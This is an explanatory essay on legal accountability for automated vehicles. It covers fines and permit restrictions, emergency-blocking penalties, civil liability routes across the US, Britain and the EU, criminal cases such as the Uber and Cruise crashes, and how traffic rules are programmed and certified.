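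### Why a fine for one driver may not deter a fleet

Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025. Suppose police ticketed one trip in 10,000, at $300 a ticket. The company would pay $30,000 a month, or three cents a trip. If fixing the fault cost $200,000 in engineers' time, the company would need more than six months of avoided fines to recover it.

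A human driver also pays only for the violations that police see, but $300 may be a large part of her weekly pay, and her licence may be at risk. A company can treat the same fine as a running cost. Philip Koopman, an engineer specialising in automated vehicle safety, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that even a ticket for several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company". He saw some validity in the argument that recording violations is enough to motivate a company, and thought that what happens after a ticket matters more than whether there is a fine.

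Legislators could make the fines larger. Britain's Act allows penalties tied to a company's turnover, and a fine that rose steeply with each repetition would give a company a reason to correct a fault early. But the amount is hard to set, because a penalty large enough to deter Waymo could ruin a start-up for one wrong turn. Even a large fine does not itself stop the cars from repeating the violation.

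Besides paying fines, a human driver in California who commits enough violations loses her licence for a time, and many places use points to keep count. Points would be awkward to apply to an ADS even if it had a licence to suspend. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, which would take someone who drives 12,000 miles a year more than 5,000 years. If all the cars shared one record, the whole fleet would soon reach a limit designed for one human and be taken off the road, even if it broke the rules far less often per mile than people do.

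Giving each car its own record would avoid this but accomplish little, because every other car runs the same software and could make the same U-turn after the Jaguar was suspended. A rate of violations per million miles would be fairer, and the DMV now collects mileage from manufacturers. But the rate would still depend on how often officers see violations and fill in the form.

### What permits can do

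California mostly enforces traffic rules against driverless cars through the company's permit, instead of the fines and points it uses for human drivers. Under its 2018 regulations, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and by June 2026 it had done so to two companies. One was Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections in August 2023, the DMV considered a complete ban too drastic and persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

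The 2026 regulations let the DMV impose that kind of limit itself. It can restrict the number of cars, their hours, or the places, roads and weather in which they operate, and require a human test driver on board. The manufacturer can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the problem. This is an advantage over points, which usually expire with time whether or not the driver has improved.

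The DMV used this approach against Waymo in November 2026. It barred the company's cars from all California freeways from 11 November as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. A social media video of another incident showed a Waymo on Highway 280 trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV mentioned "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no collision or injury.

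Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere else. It had been using freeways in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV has no authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas, but Waymo wanted to evaluate its performance before resuming there. Three $300 tickets would probably not have had the same effect.

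Restrictions of this kind also deprive passengers of a service, including on the many freeway trips that would have gone well. If the robotaxis were safer than the human drivers who replace them, the ban could even lead to more crashes. Officials must also decide that a problem is serious enough to justify a restriction, and one illegal U-turn almost certainly isn't. A company could therefore accumulate many minor violations without penalty, unless the notices showed a pattern and the DMV acted on it. The approach works best for companies that need a permit to operate, since a state that doesn't issue permits has none to restrict.

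### Blocking an ambulance

California has been more willing to impose financial penalties for violations that obstruct emergency crews. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. DeGeurin reported that as many as five Waymos in Austin blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting.

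Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also declare an area closed to automated vehicles, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the message. A company that ignores such an order can have its permit restricted or suspended.

Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2028. It provides for penalties of up to $10,000 when a company's vehicles block emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). It also requires companies to send technicians to the scene of a crash or other incident. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) complained on behalf of the state's cities that the law had not previously required companies to provide any help on the spot,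 so local crews might have to deal with a stranded car themselves.

A court imposes this penalty after a city attorney or county counsel brings a civil action, according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The court decides the amount, which goes to the city or county that sued. A police officer cannot impose the penalty, and a violation is not a crime. Ten thousand dollars is still a small sum for Waymo, and half an hour is a long delay for an ambulance. Letting cities act without waiting for the DMV may be the more important change. Cities also have a reason to sue, since they deal with the blocked streets and would keep the money.

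None of this affects a case like the San Bruno U-turn, because the car did not block anybody. In 2028, as now, police will be able to report such a U-turn to the manufacturer, but Waymo will face no penalty unless the DMV imposes one.

### When the driver blames the car

In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a man for speeding, and he told them he wasn't responsible because the car was driving itself. The police issued a warning afterwards, according to *Police issue warning after man in self-driving car says he wasn't responsible* (Blyn, 2026). Whether he was right depends on the kind of system in the car, because people use "self-driving" both for systems that the law treats as the driver and for systems that leave the human as the legal driver.

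If the car was using a Level 2 system, which only assists the driver, the driver can't excuse himself by blaming the software, because he could have braked or chosen a lower speed. An officer can write him an ordinary ticket even though software was controlling the accelerator.

Many other countries approve such systems under rules based on the same principle. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which the United States does not apply, covers Level 2 systems. If a system can start a manoeuvre on its own, the manufacturer must design it to follow national traffic rules, but "the responsibility remains with the driver". The regulation accepts that a system may not always comply, because traffic rules are complicated and differ between countries, and relies on the driver to compensate.

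This arrangement is reasonable as long as the driver is paying attention. The regulation warns that drivers may come to mistake a good system for fully automated driving. It therefore requires the car to monitor the driver and discourages manufacturers from using marketing terms that authorities have found misleading. The man in Parker may have been making excuses, or he may have believed what he told the police.

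Ticketing the driver gives him a good reason to supervise the car more closely, but the manufacturer learns nothing from it. If an update made thousands of cars drive slightly too fast, each driver could get a separate ticket, and no one would necessarily connect them. Ticketing the driver is less unfair than ticketing a robotaxi passenger would be, because the driver can take over at any moment.

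If an ADS had instead been driving the car within its operational design domain, the man would have a much better argument. Colorado does not name an operator for an ADS, so the officer could still argue that the system was only the man's tool. The man could reply that the legislature would not have allowed people to leave the driving to a machine if it meant to fine them for how the machine drove.

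## Who pays, and who can be convicted, after a crash?

A traffic fine goes to the state, so it doesn't compensate anyone the car has hurt. Suppose a car with its ADS on runs a red light in an American city and breaks a cyclist's wrist. She can sue for compensation in civil court, where she must show that her account is more likely true than not. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and, for serious offences, must usually also prove what the accused knew or intended, or that the accused was extremely careless.

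### What the cyclist has to prove

If a human had been driving, the cyclist would sue for negligence. *Mind the Gaps* lists what she would have to show: she suffered harm, the driver owed her a duty of care, he breached that duty, and the breach caused her harm. Drivers owe this duty to people around them, and running a red light is a clear breach. She would not have to explain why the driver missed the light, because he should have stopped even if he was tired or looking at his phone.

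If no human was driving, a crash victim will probably have to rely on product liability, the body of law that compensates people harmed by defective products. *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (Smith, 2017) describes three kinds of defect in US law. A manufacturing defect is a mistake in making one item, such as a badly soldered camera, and the company can be liable even if its production process was reasonable. For a design defect, the victim must generally show that the design was unreasonable, often by pointing to a reasonable alternative. For a defect in the instructions or warnings, the victim must show that the information was unreasonable.

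Running the red light probably points to a design defect, because every car of that model has the same software. The cyclist may therefore have to explain why the car did not stop. The software might have read the signal for the wrong lane, or the map might have shown the light in the wrong place. To do that, she will need the company's data and an expert who can interpret it.

Product liability can also help victims in ways that negligence doesn't. Smith expects courts to find that an ADS performed unreasonably if either a human driver or a comparable ADS would have done better, a test that becomes harder to pass as systems improve. In his example, a human driver runs a stop sign and hits an automated car. Nobody would blame a human driving the second car for failing to get out of the way, but a jury might expect software to have predicted the danger. The injured passengers could then collect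 from a manufacturer that can afford to pay, even if the careless driver has little insurance.

### Treating the software as a careless driver

*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a way for the cyclist to use negligence law after all. Widen is a law professor, and Koopman is the engineer who doubted that small fines mean much to big companies. They want legislatures to create a legal category called "computer driver". A court would ask whether the car drove at least as carefully as an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. If it did not, the computer driver would be negligent and the manufacturer would have to pay.

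This is a legal fiction, like the designations in state traffic codes, and no one has to believe that software is attentive. Unlike most of those designations, it also identifies who owes the money. The cyclist would have to prove that the light was red and that the car went through it, much as she would against a human driver.

Koopman (2023) explains in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that the standard is a reasonable driver rather than an average one. A company could not defend itself by showing that its fleet crashes less often than humans do. Likewise, twenty years of careful driving don't excuse a person who runs a red light. Smith expects product liability to work similarly, with courts generally ignoring injuries that the system prevented elsewhere.

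Judging an AI driver by the human standard could be too lenient if a machine with cameras on every side should have avoided a crash that no human could. Widen and Koopman would keep product liability for such cases. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), prepared for a congressional hearing, Koopman calls product liability a "last resort" that should not be the only option after a car runs a red light.

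A statute would still have to define "manufacturer". If one company builds the car, another writes the software and a third runs the fleet, the victim should not have to work out which one to sue. The Uniform Law Commission's register of providers would solve this problem, though its model act deals with who the legal driver is.

Others think special rules are unnecessary. Two Missouri bills in 2026 would have assigned liability for defects in automated vehicles and for negligence in operating them. The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) called such changes premature and argued that they were not needed to make the vehicles safe. Courts can adapt old rules to new machines, but early victims have to pay for the test cases while they do.

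### The seconds after a handover

Treating the computer as the legal driver is easiest when the car is empty. It is harder when a woman is reading in a Level 3 car, the system asks her to take over, and the car hits a stationary lorry four seconds later. The manufacturer may argue that she was careless too. In many US states, a victim's own carelessness reduces her compensation, and in a few it can prevent her from getting any.

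*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) divides driving into four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Rules for moving between modes would determine whether the human or the computer driver was mainly responsible at each moment. In supervisory mode, which covers Level 2 systems, the car must monitor the driver effectively, and the driver must intervene when she can reasonably be expected to know that she should.

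The draft statute in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) would give the human a protected period after a handover. A court could not find the human partly at fault for what happened during that period. The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping gives drivers ten seconds to take over, during which a car at 60 miles an hour travels about 270 metres. If the protected period were that long, the woman who hit the lorry after four seconds would keep her full claim.

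A fixed period makes outcomes easier to predict, but ten seconds may not be enough. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), Widen and Koopman themselves ask what happens if the car hands over control in a situation nobody could recover from. A sensible rule would treat the period as a minimum and still let the woman show that she could not have avoided a crash in the eleventh second.

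### What a broken wrist costs to prove

The difference between the two kinds of claim matters most when the injury is modest. Suppose the cyclist's medical bills, lost wages and pain are worth $30,000. If she can sue for negligence, she may need an expert to reconstruct the crash. *Automotive Accident Expert Witnesses*, a page from Expert Institute, which supplies experts, gives average rates of $300 an hour for reviewing a case, $350 for a deposition and $375 in court. At those rates, ten hours of review, two of deposition and four in court would cost $5,200.

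She may need several experts and many internal documents to prove that the software was defective. A Pennsylvania lawyer quoted in CostHelper's *Product Liability Attorney* estimates that such cases easily cost more than $100,000. We assume that her lawyer takes a third of the award and that she cannot recover these costs from the company.

| | Negligence of a computer driver | Defective design |
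|---|---|---|
| Award | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of proof | $5,200 | $100,000 |
| Lawyer's third | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Left for the cyclist | $14,800 | Loss of $80,000 |

On these figures, a successful negligence claim leaves the victim some money once the award exceeds $7,800, while a successful defect claim leaves her nothing until the award exceeds $150,000. If the crash had paralysed her and the award were $2 million, she would keep more than $1.2 million from a defect claim. The same law would apply to both injuries, but in practice a defect claim would be worth bringing only for the worse one.

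These numbers are rough, but court data fit the pattern. Smith examined verdicts from 2006 to 2015 and found that the median award to successful plaintiffs was $30,000 for negligent driving and $2 million for vehicle defects. Defendants won 35 per cent of the negligence cases and 53 per cent of the defect cases. Smith suggests that the cost of litigation may discourage people with less severe injuries from fully pursuing defect claims.

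Insurers settle most crashes without a lawsuit, and only 3 per cent of the motor vehicle injury cases that ended in US federal trial courts in 2015 had reached trial. A sensible company might pay the cyclist with the broken wrist, because defending the case would cost it more than $30,000. Or it might fight her claim to discourage others. Her bargaining position depends on whether she could credibly threaten to sue, and she probably couldn't, because suing would cost her $100,000.

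She might also avoid some of these costs. Smith mentions doctrines that let a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, without identifying the exact fault. If a court applied one of them to a car that ran a red light, product liability would work much like treating the computer as the driver. Marchant (2025) argues that victims should be able to use a manufacturer's failure to follow private safety standards as evidence of carelessness, and that companies that follow them should get partial protection. Showing that a company skipped a published standard may be easier than showing what was wrong with its code.

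Smith concludes that product liability is "probably compatible" with the adoption of automated driving. He expects companies to pay for a larger share of crashes but hopes there will be fewer of them, which should keep the total manageable. Waymo's million monthly trips in California suggest he was right that liability would not keep these vehicles off the road. But his rough cost estimate assumes that legal expenses stay at 1.3 per cent of crash costs, and therefore that claiming against a manufacturer costs no more than claiming against a driver. For the cyclist, that assumption is the main point in dispute. Product liability may work well enough for the industry and for people with catastrophic injuries, while leaving many people with ordinary injuries worse off than if a human driver had hit them.

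### What the designation statutes change

Many laws that make the automated driving system the driver don't much help someone who wants to sue over a crash. Alabama's law could help her show that the car broke a rule, but it doesn't name a company for her to sue.

Tennessee's designation also applies when deciding whether the vehicle's owner or lessee is liable for injury, death or property damage. This most naturally means that an owner who did nothing wrong is protected, since she was not driving. An injured cyclist would then need a claim against the manufacturer under product liability or other existing law. A lawyer might instead argue that the owner is liable because she lent her car to a careless driver, the AI system, but the legislature would probably have said so if it wanted owners to pay for crashes caused by software they cannot inspect.

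Koopman complains that manufacturers have lobbied for state laws that make anyone but themselves responsible. Protecting the owner is fair, but if the law rules out the owner as a defendant without naming another, the victim is left with the claim that is most expensive to bring.

Michigan deals with compensation in a separate section from the one that designates the automated driving system (ADS) as the legal driver or operator. When a manufacturer runs an on-demand fleet under a state scheme called a SAVE project, it must assume liability for each incident in which the ADS is at fault. This duty is subject to Michigan's no-fault insurance system, under which people claim many of their losses from an insurer without proving that anyone was careless. The section comes close to Widen and Koopman's proposal, but it does not define when software is "at fault". A court could compare the car's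 driving with that of a careful human, or require proof of a defect.

### Insurers that pay first

The cyclist would have a simpler claim in Britain. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a vehicle that causes an accident while driving itself must compensate the people injured, as Singh and Singh explain. The cyclist has to show that the vehicle was driving itself and caused the accident, but she doesn't have to find a defect or a careless person. Her compensation may still fall if she was partly to blame, for example because she rode through a red light.

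Once the insurer has paid the victim, it can recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It is much better placed to do this than the victim is. If the same fault injured 40 cyclists and the insurer paid each of them $30,000, it could spend $100,000 on proving the fault and try to recover $1.2 million. But an insurer might also settle with the manufacturer privately, or decide that a few small claims aren't worth pursuing. Drivers would then pay through their premiums, and the manufacturer would have less reason to correct the software.

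The policy can exclude or limit payments to an insured person who was injured because of prohibited changes to the software, or because she failed to install an update that she knew or should have known was critical to safety. The insurer still pays an injured stranger, and may then recover the money from the person who neglected the update. Nobody can claim under the scheme yet, because Britain has not authorised any vehicle to drive itself.

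Germany reaches a similar result by making the vehicle's keeper liable for most injuries the vehicle causes, even if nobody was at fault. The keeper must carry insurance, so the victim can usually claim from the insurer. In both countries, the cyclist can be paid without anyone having to decide whether the ADS was the driver.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union has made product liability claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A victim can claim against the carmaker and, if a component such as software was defective, against the company that made it. A car already on the market by that date generally stays under the 1985 rules, even if it crashes in 2030.

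Under the directive, the manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. A car that drives through a red light in clear weather might well meet that description.

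When the technology is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult, the directive also requires the court to presume a defect if the victim can show that one was likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence. This division of work seems sensible because the company already has the data and the engineers.

Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect did not exist when they sold the product. They cannot use it when the defect came from an update under their control, or from their failure to provide an update needed for safety. This matters for cars whose software changes every few weeks. In many countries, a manufacturer may still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

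An EU cyclist would still have to go to court if the company refused to pay, whereas in Britain the insurer has to pay first. The EU reform does more to make the manufacturer pay directly. The two approaches can work together, since an insurer that has paid a victim can rely on the directive to claim the money back.

### What a jury decided about Autopilot

After a motorcyclist collided with one of its self-driving test cars in 2017, General Motors admitted in court papers that the car had to drive with reasonable care. Widen and Koopman want a statute to establish roughly the same duty. General Motors settled with the motorcyclist, so no jury decided how much care that duty required.

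In August 2025, a Miami jury considered driving software in a car that had a human driver. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and his car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025).

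The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla's appeal is pending. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) announced a brief arguing that the verdict wrongly expands product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would put punitive damages at about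 $128 million.

The verdict shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when a human was the legal driver and behaved badly. It doesn't establish what a company owes when its car has no driver, because Autopilot is a Level 2 system and McGee was supposed to be watching the road. If the car had no driver, a jury couldn't assign most of the blame to one, as it did with McGee. The case took more than six years from crash to verdict, and few people would pursue a claim that long over a minor injury such as a broken wrist.

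### Crimes that need a guilty mind

Suppose the car running the red light kills the cyclist. Her family can claim compensation by the same routes, but whether anyone committed a crime is a separate question.

Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Intention means, roughly, aiming at a result. Recklessness means consciously taking an unreasonable risk, such as racing through a crowded market. Criminal negligence doesn't require awareness of the risk, but it usually requires much worse carelessness than a civil claim does.

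*The Google Made Me Do It* (Westbrook, 2017) uses Michigan's vehicle code to show that some offences don't require a guilty mind. Passing a flashing red signal without stopping is a civil infraction, with a fine of up to $100 plus costs, whether or not the driver noticed the signal. Driving while intoxicated is a crime even for someone who believes he is sober. But an owner who lets an intoxicated person drive commits an offence only if he does so knowingly. Westbrook points out that Michigan's 2016 law on automated vehicles did not address criminal liability, so these older provisions still apply.

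If an ADS calculates a 2 per cent chance of hitting someone and proceeds anyway, its conduct resembles recklessness. But every driver accepts some risk, and a number in a computer's memory does not show that the software understood what a death would mean. Even if the software did understand, a court could not try or imprison it. A prosecutor would do better to investigate who set the level of risk at which the system would proceed, and what they knew at the time.

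Singh and Singh describe three ways of fitting AI into existing criminal law. The first treats the system as an instrument of a human who uses it to commit a crime. This fits someone who programs a car to run over an enemy, but few crashes are deliberate. The second makes developers or users liable for crimes that were a natural and probable consequence of what they did. This could make liability too broad, because anyone who puts thousands of cars on the road can foresee that one of them will eventually hurt someone. The third would make a sufficiently autonomous system criminally responsible itself, which would require lawmakers to treat it as a legal person with moral agency.

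Westbrook suggests keeping the human user liable for minor infractions and for crimes that need no guilty mind, but letting the user seek reimbursement from the manufacturer for those crimes. Under this proposal, a manufacturer could be liable for negligent homicide, depending on the facts. Holding manufacturers liable in such cases makes sense, but the rest of the proposal would punish passengers for choices they did not make. Reimbursement would do little for a passenger who has a criminal record because of a software fault.

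### The test driver in Arizona

In practice, prosecutors have looked for a human near the controls to charge. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with its ADS engaged killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and intervene, but investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not prosecute, found problems at Uber as well. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one and had no adequate way of dealing with safety drivers who stopped paying attention.

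In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. JURIST compares her case with that of a Tesla owner in California who pleaded no contest over deaths that occurred while Autopilot was on. In both cases, prosecutors argued that the human was ultimately responsible for driving safely, despite the automation.

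It was reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible, because she had accepted a job watching the road and Herzberg might have lived if she had done it. But her employer had designed a job that people are known to be bad at and then removed the second person who might have noticed. Koopman warns about making a human a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failing machine as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A prosecutor can quickly explain a distracted driver to a jury, but it is much harder to show which manager's decision was criminal.

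This could also happen to someone reading in a Level 3 car. JURIST points out that a manufacturer cannot determine criminal law by writing in a manual that the driver may look away. Unless a statute protects her, a court could decide that she was still responsible for the car while she read. In a state that makes the ADS the operator, she would have a better defence, at least against a charge that depends on who was operating the car. For robotaxis, Koopman and Widen want legislation that makes the company liable unless the passenger was reckless or negligent, according to Gazetteer SF's *Robotaxis promise safety but legal experts warn of liability risks*.

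### What Cruise left out of its report

When an empty car hurts someone, there may be no safety driver to prosecute, as there was in Rafaela Vasquez's case. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over, as its designers had intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

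Civil liability was fairly simple. Widen argued in the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen* that a human driver who dragged the woman this way would have been liable for making her injuries worse. Since Cruise accepted that its vehicles owed other road users a duty of care, the company should be liable too. The car was empty and belonged to Cruise, so there was no passenger or separate owner to blame. Cruise reportedly settled with the woman for millions of dollars.

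The criminal case was about Cruise's crash report, not how the car drove. Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA, and its first report left out the dragging. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials the day after the crash. Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with submitting a false report to influence an investigation. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting the false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Cruise met the agreement's conditions.

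People at Cruise knew that one of its cars had dragged a woman, and the company filed a report that left this out. Prosecutors could therefore charge the company over the report, without deciding whether software can be reckless or which engineer should have anticipated a person under the car. Britain's offences of misleading the regulator also punish false reporting, and such offences would not have applied if Cruise had reported the dragging honestly. Cruise's fine was also small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and no individual faced charges.

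### When nobody is convicted

Some deaths will therefore involve a serious driving error for which no one is criminally liable. Deaths without a crime already occur when a tyre bursts or a driver has an unexpected heart attack. In *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, Giannini and Kwik (2023) argue that the characteristics of modern AI make it difficult to assign criminal liability for automated vehicles. A developer may know that a system will sometimes make mistakes without being able to predict any particular one, and hundreds of people may have contributed to the code, training data and tests.

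It is reasonable to accept that nobody is convicted after a fatal crash if the victims are compensated and the company corrects the fault. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year and courts convict 20 of the drivers. If automated cars killed 40 people a year and nobody was convicted, 60 fewer people would die each year. Convicting an engineer for an honest mistake might make other engineers less willing to write down their doubts. It could also encourage companies to keep a human supervisor mainly to take the blame.

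But if a company only has to pay compensation for deaths, it might leave a fault alone when correcting it would cost $50 million and the company expects to pay victims $20 million. A human driver who killed someone after knowingly driving with failing brakes could go to prison. It would be hard to explain to the cyclist's family why executives who knowingly did the same with 1,000 cars should only have to pay compensation. *Regulating driving automation in the European Union* (Gless and Ligeti, 2023) argues that EU lawmakers should allocate criminal liability for automated driving as well as set technical standards.

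That example is a poor reason to attribute a guilty mind to software, because the executives themselves acted with one. Prosecutors might already be able to convict them under existing laws on manslaughter and reckless endangerment if they could prove what the executives knew. France's rule on careless manufacturers makes such a case easier to start. If everyone took reasonable care and the car still killed somebody, a conviction would only satisfy the wish to punish someone.

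Uber's conduct before the Tempe crash is harder to classify because its failings were dangerous together, but perhaps none was bad enough alone for a conviction. The company removed a second person from the car, left a gap in how the software handled pedestrians, and didn't supervise its safety drivers properly. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 was written for organisations like this. A company is guilty under the Act if the way it managed its activities caused a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior managers played a substantial part in the breach. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any one manager was individually guilty, but most companies convicted under the Act have been small.

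## Who has to make the system follow the traffic rules, and how is it done?

Fines, damages and prosecutions come after a car has broken a rule or hurt somebody. Before that, a company that puts an automated driving system (ADS) on the road has to turn traffic rules written for people into software that follows them, and it may have to convince an authority that it has succeeded.

### Why a traffic code is hard to program

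Some rules are easy to program, such as a speed limit, which is a number the car can compare with its own speed. Vague standards such as "due care" are much harder. A driver joining a busy road may have to edge forward until someone lets her in, and no statute specifies how far. The US Federal Highway Administration says driving depends partly on local custom and "implicit negotiation between vehicle operators". It adds that a court may have to decide how a law based on reasonableness applies. An engineer has to make that decision in advance for every situation the car might meet, rather than afterwards for a single case as a judge does.

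Rules also work in combination. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that whether a left turn is legal may depend on the signal, the road markings and right of way all at once. Rules also vary from place to place and can change at a city boundary, often without a sign to mark the change. FHWA's examples include right turns on a red light and the duty to move over for emergency workers.

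The software also has to handle lawful exceptions. In Britain, a driver normally may not cross a solid white line in the middle of the road, but may do so to pass a stationary vehicle if the way is clear. Presumably this doesn't permit overtaking a queue at a red light, so the software has to distinguish a parked van from one waiting in traffic. The car could get stuck behind the parked van if the software omits the exception, or meet oncoming traffic if it applies the exception too broadly.

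Sometimes every available move breaks a rule. If an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light, the car may be unable to let it through without crossing the stop line. A human driver improvises, but a programmer has to decide beforehand which rule matters more.

### Attempts to write the rules down

Some researchers have translated traffic rules into temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at every moment, or within a set time after some event. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of such methods, lists separate projects on motorways, intersections and exceptions to the rules. For motorways, Maierhofer and colleagues drew on German traffic law, the Vienna Convention and court decisions.

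To apply the rule about keeping a safe distance, software can calculate a minimum gap in metres from the speeds and braking power of two vehicles, and check it many times a second. But if another driver cuts in, the gap becomes too short even though the car behind did nothing wrong. The formal version of the rule therefore needs a grace period for restoring the gap, and someone has to decide whether it lasts two seconds or five. If the traffic code doesn't specify a number, the engineer who chooses one has in effect added a clause to the code, and a court might later disagree with that choice.

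Motorways are also the easy case, because they normally have no pedestrians, parked vans or traffic lights. When rules conflict, one method in the survey looks for the "least-violating" plan. Engineers rank the rules by priority, and the software chooses the manoeuvre that violates them least under that ranking. This always produces an answer, but legislatures seldom publish a ranking, so the company has to supply its own.

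In a proof of concept, FHWA set out to handle local variation in traffic laws by connecting a database of those laws to a standard driving platform. The software retrieves the laws for the car's location, either from a copy downloaded before the trip or over a live connection. This would help with specific rules, such as whether a car may turn right on red, but it wouldn't help much with a duty to take reasonable care, because the wording of that duty doesn't settle how to drive when a child is standing near the kerb.

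China's Ministry of Public Security has concentrated on testing the finished car. Its road safety institute divides driving into 12 core tasks and applies 398 criteria in simulation, on closed sites and on public roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025). The institute identified inconsistent compliance with traffic rules as a key risk, and China is using its findings in a pilot project for Level 3 cars. So many criteria should expose many faults, but someone had to decide what counts as meeting each one, and a car that meets all 398 could still encounter a situation that none of them covers.

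### What the manufacturer has to show

The United Nations' vehicle regulators require an ADS to comply with traffic laws, and since nobody can list every situation, they make the manufacturer prove that it does. On 24 June 2026 they adopted two texts with harmonised technical requirements, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, both of which apply to systems at Level 3 and above. According to UNECE, quoted in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must show "compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials".

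The first requirement is that the manufacturer have a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for developing, producing and monitoring the ADS throughout its life. Auditors must be able to examine this system. Draft guidance refers to staff training, lines of communication and the competence of the people who make safety decisions. An audit might catch failings like Uber's poor supervision of its safety drivers before the Tempe crash.

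The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. To show that its cars will stay stopped for a school bus, it might argue that the cameras recognise the bus's flashing lights and that the software prioritises waiting for the bus over keeping traffic moving. Test results would support each step. A reviewer could look for the weakest step, perhaps by asking what happens when the car approaches from a side street. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single pass mark for performance.

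Much of the evidence will come from simulation, so the company has to show that its simulator is realistic enough to trust. The authority can run its own tests to confirm the company's claims. Proposals for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let the authority test a system at the edge of its operational design domain or outside it. They would also require the company to find the root cause of any collision during testing. If the ADS contributed to the collision, the company would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

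After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars in service and report significant safety events. The cars must record safety data. The draft guidance also covers records of when the system was switched on and off, which should help settle disputes about who was driving.

The company writes the argument, runs most of the tests and collects the data, so a reviewer can miss whatever the company left out. NHTSA's Jonathan Morrison wants something more definite for the United States. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), he described plans for tests of "behavioral competencies" that would let manufacturers "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. He aims to finish them before President Trump's term ends.

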